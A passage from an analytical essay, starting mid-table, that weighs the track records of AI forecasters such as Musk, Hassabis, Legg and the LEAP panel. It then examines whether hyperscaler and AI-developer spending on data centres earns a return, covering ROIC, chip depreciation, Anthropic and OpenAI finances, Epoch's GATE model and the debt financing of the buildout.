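| January 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things by the end of 2025 | In October 2026 production was still at an early stage, and Tesla gave no count |

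From 2015 to 2025, Musk said almost every year that full self-driving was about a year away. These forecasts were almost useless for predicting when it would arrive. Tesla did eventually carry paying passengers, so people who concluded that it would never happen were also wrong.

Musk's record on self-driving forecasts doesn't apply to all his claims. xAI built Colossus 1 far faster than normal. He has been much more reliable at predicting how fast his companies can build things engineers already know how to build than when a machine will learn to do something new. The current promise to deliver Optimus robots to outside customers around the end of 2027 depends on Tesla's unfinished work on hands, reliability and AI, so it should be judged like the self-driving forecasts.

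### Who has been right about AI

The best recent comparison across groups is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd. It looks back over 18 months of forecasts and finds that nearly everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it took six to 18 months.

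Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year series of surveys that puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scores his own answers too.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
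| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
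| When AI solves a famous open problem in maths | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd also missed the last one badly, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Even *AI 2027*, known for its aggressive dates, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which still makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But the scenario described what its creators considered the single most likely path, and their median dates were later.

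These results are good evidence that having a stake in AI has not recently made people less accurate than outsiders, but weaker evidence that leaders forecast well. The panel gave numerical answers to fixed questions, whereas anyone scoring a leader's interview has to choose which remarks to count and decide what they meant. Progress during the 18 months was also well above its older trend, so anyone who habitually predicted faster progress would have been more accurate than the other forecasters, but would have been less accurate than them in a slowdown. The rows are not independent either, because the same improvement in models raises maths scores, programming scores and revenue together.

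Todd also has a stake, since he writes a newsletter about AGI and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of it by 2030. His scoring is more believable because he reports his own failures in detail, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that now looks too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Their mistakes were about benchmarks and revenue. Todd's results are therefore less informative for someone who defines AGI by its effect on the economy than for someone who defines it by what models can do.

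Choosing different forecasts can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest predictions and had settled five of them by September 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included forecasts by Musk and Amodei, Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's old claim that radiologists would become obsolete. The site's score is compatible with Todd's rule, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on a yes-or-no scale but as only slightly optimistic under Todd's rule.

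Outside forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored an online survey and found the median forecast close on most benchmarks. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The same forecasters underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Forecasts for 2026 became outdated faster. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a time-horizon prediction from mid-January that already looked clearly too low by early March.

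The sceptics' record is mixed as well. Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of claims about AI, correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025. But in July 2025 he dismissed former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI's progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and Schmidt turned out to be right.

Reported survey answers also need checking against the original question. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of one question after publishing *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked people to predict what share of the panel would later pick each description of AI progress, but the institute had reported the answers as the panel's own probabilities.

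### Hassabis and Legg

In October 2026 Hassabis said that he expected AGI within two to three years, between October 2028 and October 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", but accounts of it differ. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and asking it to derive general relativity. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), the cut-off is 1901 and the system has to reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A model might pass one version and fail the other, so anyone using the test to check Hassabis's forecast needs to know which version he means.

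Hassabis works for a company that gains from excitement about AI, but he also has a reason to avoid predicting a short timeline. He opposes writing rules for AI before people understand it better, on the grounds that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". A short timeline makes that position harder to defend because it leaves governments less time to wait. This is slight evidence that he is sincere.

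His change of job looks like a sacrifice, since he gave up running Google DeepMind to concentrate on AGI strategy and science. But he moved while the company's next flagship model was late and well-known researchers were leaving, so he may have had other reasons. He also plans to spend more time on drug discovery at Isomorphic Labs, which would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrived.

Hassabis has moved his forecast earlier. 程 reports that for a long time he said five to ten years, then three to five at the start of 2026, and now two to three. Some of that drop is just the passing of time. The midpoint of three to five years from January 2026 is January 2030, and the midpoint of two to three years from October is April 2029, so the expected date moved about nine months earlier. Musk's self-driving dates, by contrast, kept moving later. The size of Hassabis's change is uncertain because, as Kanchwala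 notes, other outlets reported longer ranges from him in early 2026.

A commenter on *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* objects that Hassabis expects AGI soon even though he lists several unsolved research problems and may not know the full list. The commenter suggests forecasting each missing ability separately, such as learning continually, planning at several levels and having original ideas. If five such problems each had a 70% chance of being solved by 2029 and were independent, the chance of solving all five would be 0.7^5, or about 17%. If one advance would solve them all, the chance would be 70%. Hassabis has not said where his own estimate falls between those figures, and knowing that would be more useful than hearing him repeat the date.

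Legg's forecast is easier to check. In December 2025, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. That deadline is thirteen months away, when anyone can check the forecast against his definition.

Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg, although both founders seem to be saying "about 2028". Hassabis's definition resembles Legg's full AGI. In 2025, Legg gave dates that put minimal AGI around the end of 2027 and full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, at least a year after Hassabis's range ends.

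Legg also has an unusually long public record of forecasts. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), written in December 2009, before he helped start DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, with an average of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. He wrote that he had already been saying 2025 for ten years. His shorter forecasts from that time came true two or three years late, which is a good record for forecasts made about a decade ahead in this subject. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and the first officially ranked machine to do so appeared in 2022. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, hearing, movement and language within eight years. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that handled images, text and robot control, came out in 2022.

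People with less at stake have given much later dates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. That was before ChatGPT, and superforecasters' predictions of AI progress have since been the furthest off, so 2081 deserves little weight now. Todd's rule gives a rough alternative. If developments take one to three times as long as AI leaders predict, Hassabis's two to three years becomes two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long, but it seems sensible to treat his range as the early part of a wider one.

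### "They would say that, wouldn't they?"

A forecast from someone who profits from it can still be evidence, though it can be weaker evidence than an independent expert's forecast. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2029, and a chief executive then predicts it. If the executive would make that prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the prediction is 1.5 times as likely if it is true. The odds go from 30:70 to 45:70, and the reader's estimate rises to 39%. An independent expert who would make the same prediction 70% of the time when it was true and 20% when it was false would raise the estimate to 60%. If the executive would make the prediction either way, the estimate should stay at 30% rather than fall, because a motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false.

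Dismissing Legg's timeline because he has money at stake also assumes that the money came before the belief, but it came after. In 2009, five years before Google bought DeepMind, he was a researcher with a blog. In a post that *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* discusses, he proposed a kind of venture fund to back several promising AGI teams. His central estimate has hardly changed since then, so Google's money cannot have produced it.

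People who expect AGI soon are the ones who found AGI companies. Someone who thought in 2010 that it was a century away would have worked on something else. AI Impacts (2018) reports that nearly half of the 60 people surveyed at AGI-11, a 2011 research conference, expected AGI before 2030. When a commenter asked Legg why he was so confident although other experts disagreed, he replied that the few people he had asked had similar estimates, but that there was quite likely a selection bias in whom he asked and in who bothered to study the subject.

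So the leaders of AI companies would believe in short timelines whether or not short timelines were correct. They are therefore more likely to be sincere, but their agreement is much weaker evidence. Three executives who reached their views independently, each with the 1.5 ratio above, would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 59%. If all three are in the job because they share one belief, they count for little more than one executive, and the estimate should stay near 39%.

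### "They're spending billions, so they must believe it"

Most of the spending on data centres makes sense without AGI, because cloud customers are waiting for capacity, better recommendation systems sell more advertising, and no company wants to fall behind. This weakens the argument, which some make, that nobody would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres without truly expecting AGI. Alphabet's supply agreements run to about 2030 and some of its energy contracts to 2054. Those purchases could pay off if AGI arrived in 2028, in 2040 or never, so we can infer almost nothing from them about which date Alphabet's leaders expect.

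The executives who make these forecasts mostly spend other people's money. If a data centre fails, shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss, while the executive keeps their salary and the proceeds from shares already sold. Meta's partners, for example, are paying for most of its data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. An executive would provide far better evidence by putting most of their own fortune into an investment that pays off only if AGI comes early.

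Defining AGI, setting a date and staking personal money on the forecast would prove only that the forecaster is sincere. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. No chief executive has committed to as much, but *2025 in AI predictions* scores his forecast as false.

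Spending is better evidence of a buyer's beliefs about timelines when the buyer would regret it if AGI came late. A developer that cut back on serving paying customers to make room for one enormous training run would be giving up assured revenue in the hope of an early result. Tesla's purchase of machines to build a million robots a year, before it has a finished robot, is also evidence of this kind, because the machines will lose value while they sit unused. Tesla has since lowered its 2026 spending guidance, and a reader who counted the purchase as evidence of Musk's confidence should also take the lower guidance into account.

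## Working out whether the spending earns a return

Shareholders and lenders decide how much more money AI companies can raise, so their opinion of the returns affects the pace of AI development even when they are wrong. They usually start with the revenue the spending has brought in, then look at signed orders, free cash flow, depreciation and return on invested capital (ROIC).

### Revenue, orders and cash

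Revenue gained per dollar of capex is the rise in yearly revenue divided by the capex that probably produced it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. The hyperscalers spent $416 billion on capex in 2025, so each dollar seems to have brought in about 18 cents of new yearly revenue.

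That number depends heavily on which spending and revenue are counted. If the chips that earned the money were mostly bought in 2024, when capex was $241 billion, the figure is 31 cents. The calculation also includes spending on warehouses that have nothing to do with AI, and leaves out what Alphabet and Meta earn from better-targeted advertising. It treats a dollar of revenue that costs 90 cents to earn the same as one that costs 20 cents.

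Order backlog is the value of signed contracts that a company has not yet fulfilled. A growing backlog suggests that new data centres will have customers when they open, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the customers can pay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November, Anthropic had promised to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic can pay that only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it, so the contract is weaker evidence of demand than the same amount spread over a thousand ordinary businesses. Backlog also doesn't measure the cost of fulfilling the orders.

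Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, is harder to inflate through accounting choices. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had a combined $62 billion in free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

Free cash flow makes fast growth look like failure. Suppose a data centre costs $39 billion and brings in $23 billion of cash a year, which is close to the Morgan Stanley estimates below. It pays for itself in under two years. But a company that owns one and builds another has a free cash flow of minus $16 billion, and if it doubles its capacity every year, its free cash flow stays negative. It turns positive only when growth falls below about 59% a year. A company can also improve its free cash flow immediately by cancelling good projects,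 or by renting buildings instead of buying them.

### Depreciation and ROIC

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years the company expects to use it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if depreciated over four years but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer life raises reported profit, though the chip and its price are the same.

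Depreciation also lags spending, because it starts only when an asset goes into service. Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June. If even half of that was servers with a six-year life, putting them into service will add about $10 billion a year to its costs.

ROIC is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital invested to earn it. Investors compare it with the return they could get elsewhere at similar risk. Morgan Stanley has estimated it for a gigawatt of AI computing under three business models, which 李, in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, sets out:

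| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | ROIC |
|---|---|---|
| A developer sells access to its models and owns the chips | $30.4 billion | 46% |
| A cloud company rents out chips | $23 billion | 31% |
| A developer sells access to its models and rents the chips | $40.5 billion | 25% |

Morgan Stanley has a conflict of interest. It and Goldman Sachs led the 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares to the public, and in July it published investment advice titled *Buying the AI Infrastructure Dip* (2026). That is a reason to check how much the estimates depend on how long the chips are assumed to last.

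For the developer that owns its chips, Morgan Stanley puts after-tax profit at $17.9 billion a year per gigawatt. In billions of dollars:

1. The investment is 17.9 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 38.9, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 38.
2. If servers are 65% of it, as in Alphabet's latest quarter, they cost about 25.3.
3. Over six years that is 4.22 a year of depreciation. Over three years it is 8.44, so yearly costs rise by 4.22.
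4. At a 21% tax rate, after-tax profit falls by 4.22 × 0.79 ≈ 3.33, to 14.57.
5. ROIC falls to 14.57 ÷ 38.9 ≈ 37%.

The same steps work for a company that only rents out chips, if a gigawatt costs it the same amount.

| | Developer with its own chips | Company renting out chips |
|---|---|---|
| After-tax profit, six-year life | $17.9 billion | $12.1 billion |
| ROIC, six-year life | 46% | 31% |
| After-tax profit, three-year life | $14.6 billion | $8.7 billion |
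| ROIC, three-year life | 37% | 22% |

The rental company and the developer each lose about 8.6 percentage points of ROIC, but the rental company loses more than a quarter of its profit and the developer less than a fifth. All this assumes that Morgan Stanley used a six-year life. If it used five, the developer's ROIC would fall only to 39%.

Returns for both businesses still look good with a three-year chip life. A 20% drop in rents with no change in costs would also reduce the rental company's ROIC to about 22%, and the same drop combined with a short chip life would reduce it to about 13%.

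*Beyond the Numbers* (2026), from the American brokerage LPL Financial, estimates that an average hyperscaler cloud business earns a ROIC in the mid-teens, much lower than Morgan Stanley's starting figure. Morgan Stanley's figure is for a single gigawatt of recent chips, while LPL modelled a whole cloud business over several years, which probably explains much of the difference. Taking 8.6 points off 15% leaves about 6%, which is less than many investors would accept. So the life of a chip could decide whether an average cloud business is a good investment, though it doesn't for Morgan Stanley's gigawatt.

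ROIC can also mislead, because invested capital shrinks as a company depreciates its assets. A steady profit from an ageing data centre therefore becomes a higher return each year. After three years of a six-year depreciation schedule, the $38.9 billion would fall to about $26 billion, ignoring depreciation on the buildings. The same $17.9 billion profit would then be a 68% return, although the business had not improved.

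The 46% also leaves out most of the cost of developing a model, so it is the return on selling a model that somebody has already paid to develop. A profit of $17.9 billion after tax is about $22.7 billion before tax, so Morgan Stanley must have assumed total costs of only $7.7 billion. Server depreciation accounts for $4.2 billion of that and running the data centre for $0.9 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. That leaves at most $2.6 billion for buildings, staff, sales and research. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, or roughly $8 billion for each gigawatt it had at the end of the year.

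### How long a chip lasts

Michael Burry, who has bet against Nvidia, argues that the big technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. Rajgopal cites Burry's estimate that the biggest of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

That estimate dates from November 2025, and the companies have bought many more servers since. The consensus forecast is that hyperscalers will spend about $470 billion on processors and servers in 2026. Depreciating this equipment over three years instead of six would add a sixth of its cost, about $78 billion, to each full year's depreciation. If Burry is right that the equipment has a short life, his total is now probably too low.

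Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagreed at a conference in November 2026, saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, argues that the prices customers still pay to rent older chips are evidence against Burry's warning.

Old chips that rent at high prices are clearly still useful, but those prices come from the shortage that pushed up rents in early 2026. A four-year-old chip can bring in good income while newer ones are sold out, then lose most of it once supply catches up. As Rajgopal points out, the market for used AI chips is also thin, so today's price may be a poor guide to the price in 2028.

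Replacement cost is a better test because it does not depend on how badly buyers need chips this year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so after three years the same computing power costs 1 ÷ 1.3³, or about 46%, of the original price. A three-year-old chip is worth 50% of its original cost on a six-year depreciation schedule and nothing on a three-year schedule. The six-year figure is much closer to 46%, but it is still somewhat generous because an old chip uses more electricity than a new one of the same speed and has fewer working years left. A life of four or five years seems easier to defend than three or six.

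Correct depreciation would not show whether the chips were a good investment. Rajgopal separates these two questions and adds a third, which is how much a company has to spend just to keep its position. Warren Buffett called this maintenance spending. A developer might have to buy new chips every two years to match its rivals, even if the old ones still run perfectly. In that case, neither a three-year nor a six-year depreciation schedule would reflect the cost of staying in business.

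At least for now, the dispute affects profits more than the pace of AI. The world's stock of AI compute is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of it (1 ÷ 2.5³). Scrapping all of them would undo less than a month of growth.

### Whether a model repays its development

Chip owners depend on developers being able to pay to rent the chips, and most developers have been losing money. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei say the losses are misleading because each model earns back its development cost. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to develop last year and earns $2 billion this year after running costs. If the company spends $4 billion this year on developing the next model, it reports a $2 billion loss, even though the first model earned twice its development cost.

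Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested this on GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for each model, so they estimated the revenue and costs of all its products from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it in December.

| GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's main model | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Compute to serve users | 4 |
| Gross profit | 2 |
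| Staff outside research | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Research and development in the four months before release | 5 |

OpenAI's gross profit was about 30% of revenue, compared with 60% to 80% at a typical software company. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, it roughly broke even, but it still owed Microsoft about 20% of revenue. Revenue from the GPT-5 products therefore covered the computers they ran on, and perhaps the people who sold them, but not their development. At half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, earning back the $5 billion development cost would have taken ten months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

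The $5 billion is the weakest number in the comparison. Sevilla and colleagues started counting in April 2025, after OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, and an earlier start would have made GPT-5 look worse. But some of the research they counted will also help later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 overstates that model's cost. The estimates rest largely on press reports, and Epoch AI, which published them, has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

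The cost of serving free users also obscures how profitable paying customers are. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion on compute for paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion for all users, while its revenue was about $13.1 billion. On paying users alone, its gross margin was therefore about 66%, which is normal for software. The compute for free users was in effect a marketing budget. OpenAI could cut it, or recover some of it by showing advertisements, which Sevilla and colleagues think could bring in $2 to $15 billion a year. The harder problem is that each model has little time to earn revenue before a better one appears.

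### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned in 2026

Anthropic has since come closer to making the sums work. Its stock-market filings give results for the whole company, including research.

| Anthropic, 2026 ($ billion) | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

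After paying to run its models and develop new ones, Anthropic had almost $1 billion left in the second quarter. That is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer can make money without waiting for AGI. But it is only one quarter, and Anthropic lost money in the next.

The third-quarter loss had two main causes. Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Of the two, only the compute cost is relevant to whether AI is profitable. Total spending on compute rose from about 48% of revenue in the second quarter to almost 60% in the third.

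Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also found signs of pressure on prices. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the growth in revenue. Even without share-based pay and the donation charges, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. (Its headline net loss of $23.3 billion looks far worse, but came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.)

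Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion a year, a little more than it spends now, but the payments will probably be uneven. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue will have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

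OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its annualised revenue passed $40 billion by August, but it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A full year of revenue at August's rate would cover about four-fifths of that bill, leaving nothing for other costs. SaaStr's *Anthropic just passed OpenAI in revenue*, a weak source, reports that OpenAI projects an $85 billion loss in 2028 and expects to break even only after 2030.

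Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not quite comparable. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Anthropic's revenue lead is therefore smaller than it looks. So is the gap between the share of revenue Anthropic spends on compute (48% or 60%) and the share OpenAI spends.

### How markets judged the third quarter

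Alphabet reported in late October that revenue at Google Cloud had more than doubled in a year. Its shares then fell almost 13%, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Chittum calls it the worst trading day in the company's history.

Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion was one reason for the $500 billion fall in its value. But that shortfall is too small to explain the fall by itself, and some of it came from a European fine and from buying inventory for TPU systems that Alphabet plans to sell. Investors must also have lowered their expectations of profit for many years ahead. Google Search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and some investors feared that AI was taking revenue from Search, Alphabet's most profitable business. If they are right, part of the return on AI spending is money that Alphabet used to earn without it.

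Amazon's shares fell roughly 7% after its results missed forecasts. Microsoft's rose about 4%. Its revenue from Azure, its cloud business, was up 48%, its profits beat expectations and its capex was lower than analysts had predicted. The three companies differed in so many ways that their share prices cannot show how much investors disliked the capex itself.

Investors had been less patient since the summer, however. In July, Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after it raised its capex forecast and reported its first negative free cash flow since its 2004 stock-market listing, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*, quote an investment manager who said of capex that "now it is the less the better". Shares in Apple, which spends little on AI, rose 15% that month.

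Yet investors were eager to buy shares in an AI developer. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, the most any company has raised in a stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price of just over $97 implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had estimated days earlier in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Perhaps investors expect developers to keep most of the profit from AI and the companies building data centres to bear most of the cost.

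### How much revenue would be enough

LPL's July 2026 estimate of a mid-teens ROIC requires the average hyperscaler cloud business to grow by more than 30% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would multiply its revenue by at least 3.7. Growth since then has been well above that rate. Google Cloud more than doubled, Azure grew 48%, and Amazon expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. A business that grew 48% a year for two years would need only about 19% a year for the next three to reach the same multiple.

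But some of that growth comes from AI developers spending investors' money. What Anthropic pays to rent computing from Google and Amazon counts as their revenue whether or not Anthropic makes a profit. A better test is whether the people and businesses who use AI pay enough to support AI developers and their suppliers.

A rough answer follows from the same $38.9 billion gigawatt. To earn 10% after tax, its owner needs about $4.9 billion of profit before tax. Add $4.2 billion for server depreciation, $0.7 billion for buildings that last 20 years and $0.9 billion of running costs:

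4.9 + 4.2 + 0.7 + 0.9 = $10.7 billion of revenue a year

Each dollar invested needs to bring in about 27.5 cents of revenue a year. Hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2026 totals about $1.43 trillion on the consensus forecast, so it needs to bring in roughly $390 billion a year, or about $550 billion if servers last three years.

The whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite. So customers were paying about half of what the spending requires, or less if chips wear out quickly. The true gap may be narrower, because not all the capex was for AI, much of the 2026 equipment is not running yet, and the market estimate may leave out revenue from better advertising. But developers also keep some of the $200 billion instead of passing it on to chip owners, which widens the gap.

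Sceptics can point out that the revenue needed to earn a return keeps rising. Another $1 trillion of capex in 2027 would raise it to about $670 billion a year, more than three times the August figure. Prices are falling, rivals copy one another's advances within months, and Anthropic's growth has slowed sharply from one quarter to the next.

Optimists can reply that the slower growth is still very fast. Revenue that rises 47% a quarter grows almost fivefold in a year. Frontier developers' combined revenue grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026, and Microsoft and others still cannot meet demand. You and Bye argue that revenue would keep rising for some time even if models stopped improving, because most potential users have not yet adopted the existing ones.

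Morgan Stanley makes a much bolder optimistic case. It expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI in 2027, and estimates that the total market AI could eventually serve is $50 to $60 trillion. Reaching $812 billion would require the market to grow about fourfold from its August size, even before counting consumers. The $50 to $60 trillion estimate is at least as large as the roughly $50 trillion that all the world's workers earn in a year. AI could create some new spending, but a market estimate of that size is not a reasonable forecast of revenue.

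The bank also expects the four largest companies' operating cash flow to grow from $739 billion in 2026 to $1.23 trillion in 2028, which would make them much less dependent on borrowing. But it forecasts that their data centre capex will reach $1.64 trillion in 2028, about $410 billion more than their cash flow. New debt of $90 billion would reduce that gap to about $320 billion. The capex figures probably include data centres that other companies pay for and the hyperscalers lease, since the bank's total for 2026 is already far above the companies' own guidance. If so, the hyperscalers would borrow less but owe more rent.

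The spending to date looks recoverable if revenue doubles or triples and chips last at least four years. To recover the planned spending, revenue would have to keep growing at close to its record pace.

### Why an economic model recommends $25 trillion

A well-known calculation from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the world economy, suggests that companies are investing far too little. In the model, investment buys effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model computes the investment path that maximizes people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

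For 2025, the answer was $25 trillion, about a quarter of everything the world produced. The hyperscalers' 2026 capex is about 3% of that.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, explain that the number is so high because full automation would be so valuable. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce value on that scale. If spending an extra $25 trillion brought full automation forward by a year, and that year was worth $50 trillion, the world would gain more than it spent. The gain is even larger in the model, because AI workers can multiply much faster than people can, so output would keep growing after automation.

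The optimal investment remains large after some obvious corrections. Potlogea and Ho added a gap between the value of research to society and its return to investors, and the initial investment barely changed. When they also assumed a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, the optimal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or around $16 trillion.

There are still good reasons to doubt the model. Its standard version forecasts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. The economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out this forecast as unbelievable, and Potlogea and Ho themselves call it far too aggressive. *GATE* leaves out shortages of training data and does not separate physical tasks from mental ones, so it cannot capture how far robots lag behind. At $38 billion a gigawatt, $25 trillion would buy more than 650 gigawatts of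 data centres. Morgan Stanley estimates that the four largest hyperscalers had about 36 gigawatts in 2025, and the world's chip factories could not have supplied the chips for even a small part of the difference in a year.

Even an investor who accepted every equation in *GATE* would have no reason to follow its advice, because the model works out what a single benevolent planner should do if they controlled the whole economy and counted the benefits to everyone, while an investor counts only profit. If AI made most goods much cheaper, customers would get much of the gain, and competitors would take much of the rest, as Google did when it caught up with GPT-5 in three months. Governments might also tax unusually large AI profits or restrict the use of AI. And no investor has $25 trillion or could persuade the world to give up a quarter of its income for a year.

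Potlogea and Ho list several of these explanations and admit they do not know which matters most. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. This claim is about the benefit to society, so it is almost no help to a pension fund deciding whether to buy Alphabet's shares. AI could be worth trillions to the public and still earn its owners less than a government bond.

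## Forecasting progress if spending slows

Investors who expect poor returns from data centres will supply less money for new ones. Spending could also slow because it can't keep taking a larger share of the world's money and factory capacity every year. Either way, companies would keep running their existing chips and buying some new ones, so progress would slow rather than stop. How much it slowed would depend on how far spending fell and how much of the current pace comes from compute.

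### Who lends the money

Every large hyperscaler except Microsoft has sold bonds in 2026. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) counts about $99 billion from Amazon, $80 billion from Alphabet and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Brill runs bond funds for the asset manager Invesco, which may own some of this debt. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds over the whole year, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

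Other borrowing is done by separate companies rather than by the hyperscalers themselves. Typically, a company that exists only to own one data centre signs a long lease with a hyperscaler, then borrows the construction money against the promised rent. At that stage the hyperscaler's accounts show none of this debt. Some of the loans come from private credit, meaning funds and insurers that lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt.

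Published totals for AI borrowing differ enormously because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Who counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Over $305 billion | Bonds sold by hyperscalers in 2026 | Bank of England |
| Over $680 billion | Debt for advanced computing issued by October 2026, by all kinds of company | US Federal Reserve |
| Over $3 trillion | Leases that have not started, minimum-purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large companies | US Federal Reserve |
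| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debt and contractual commitments together | Bank of England |

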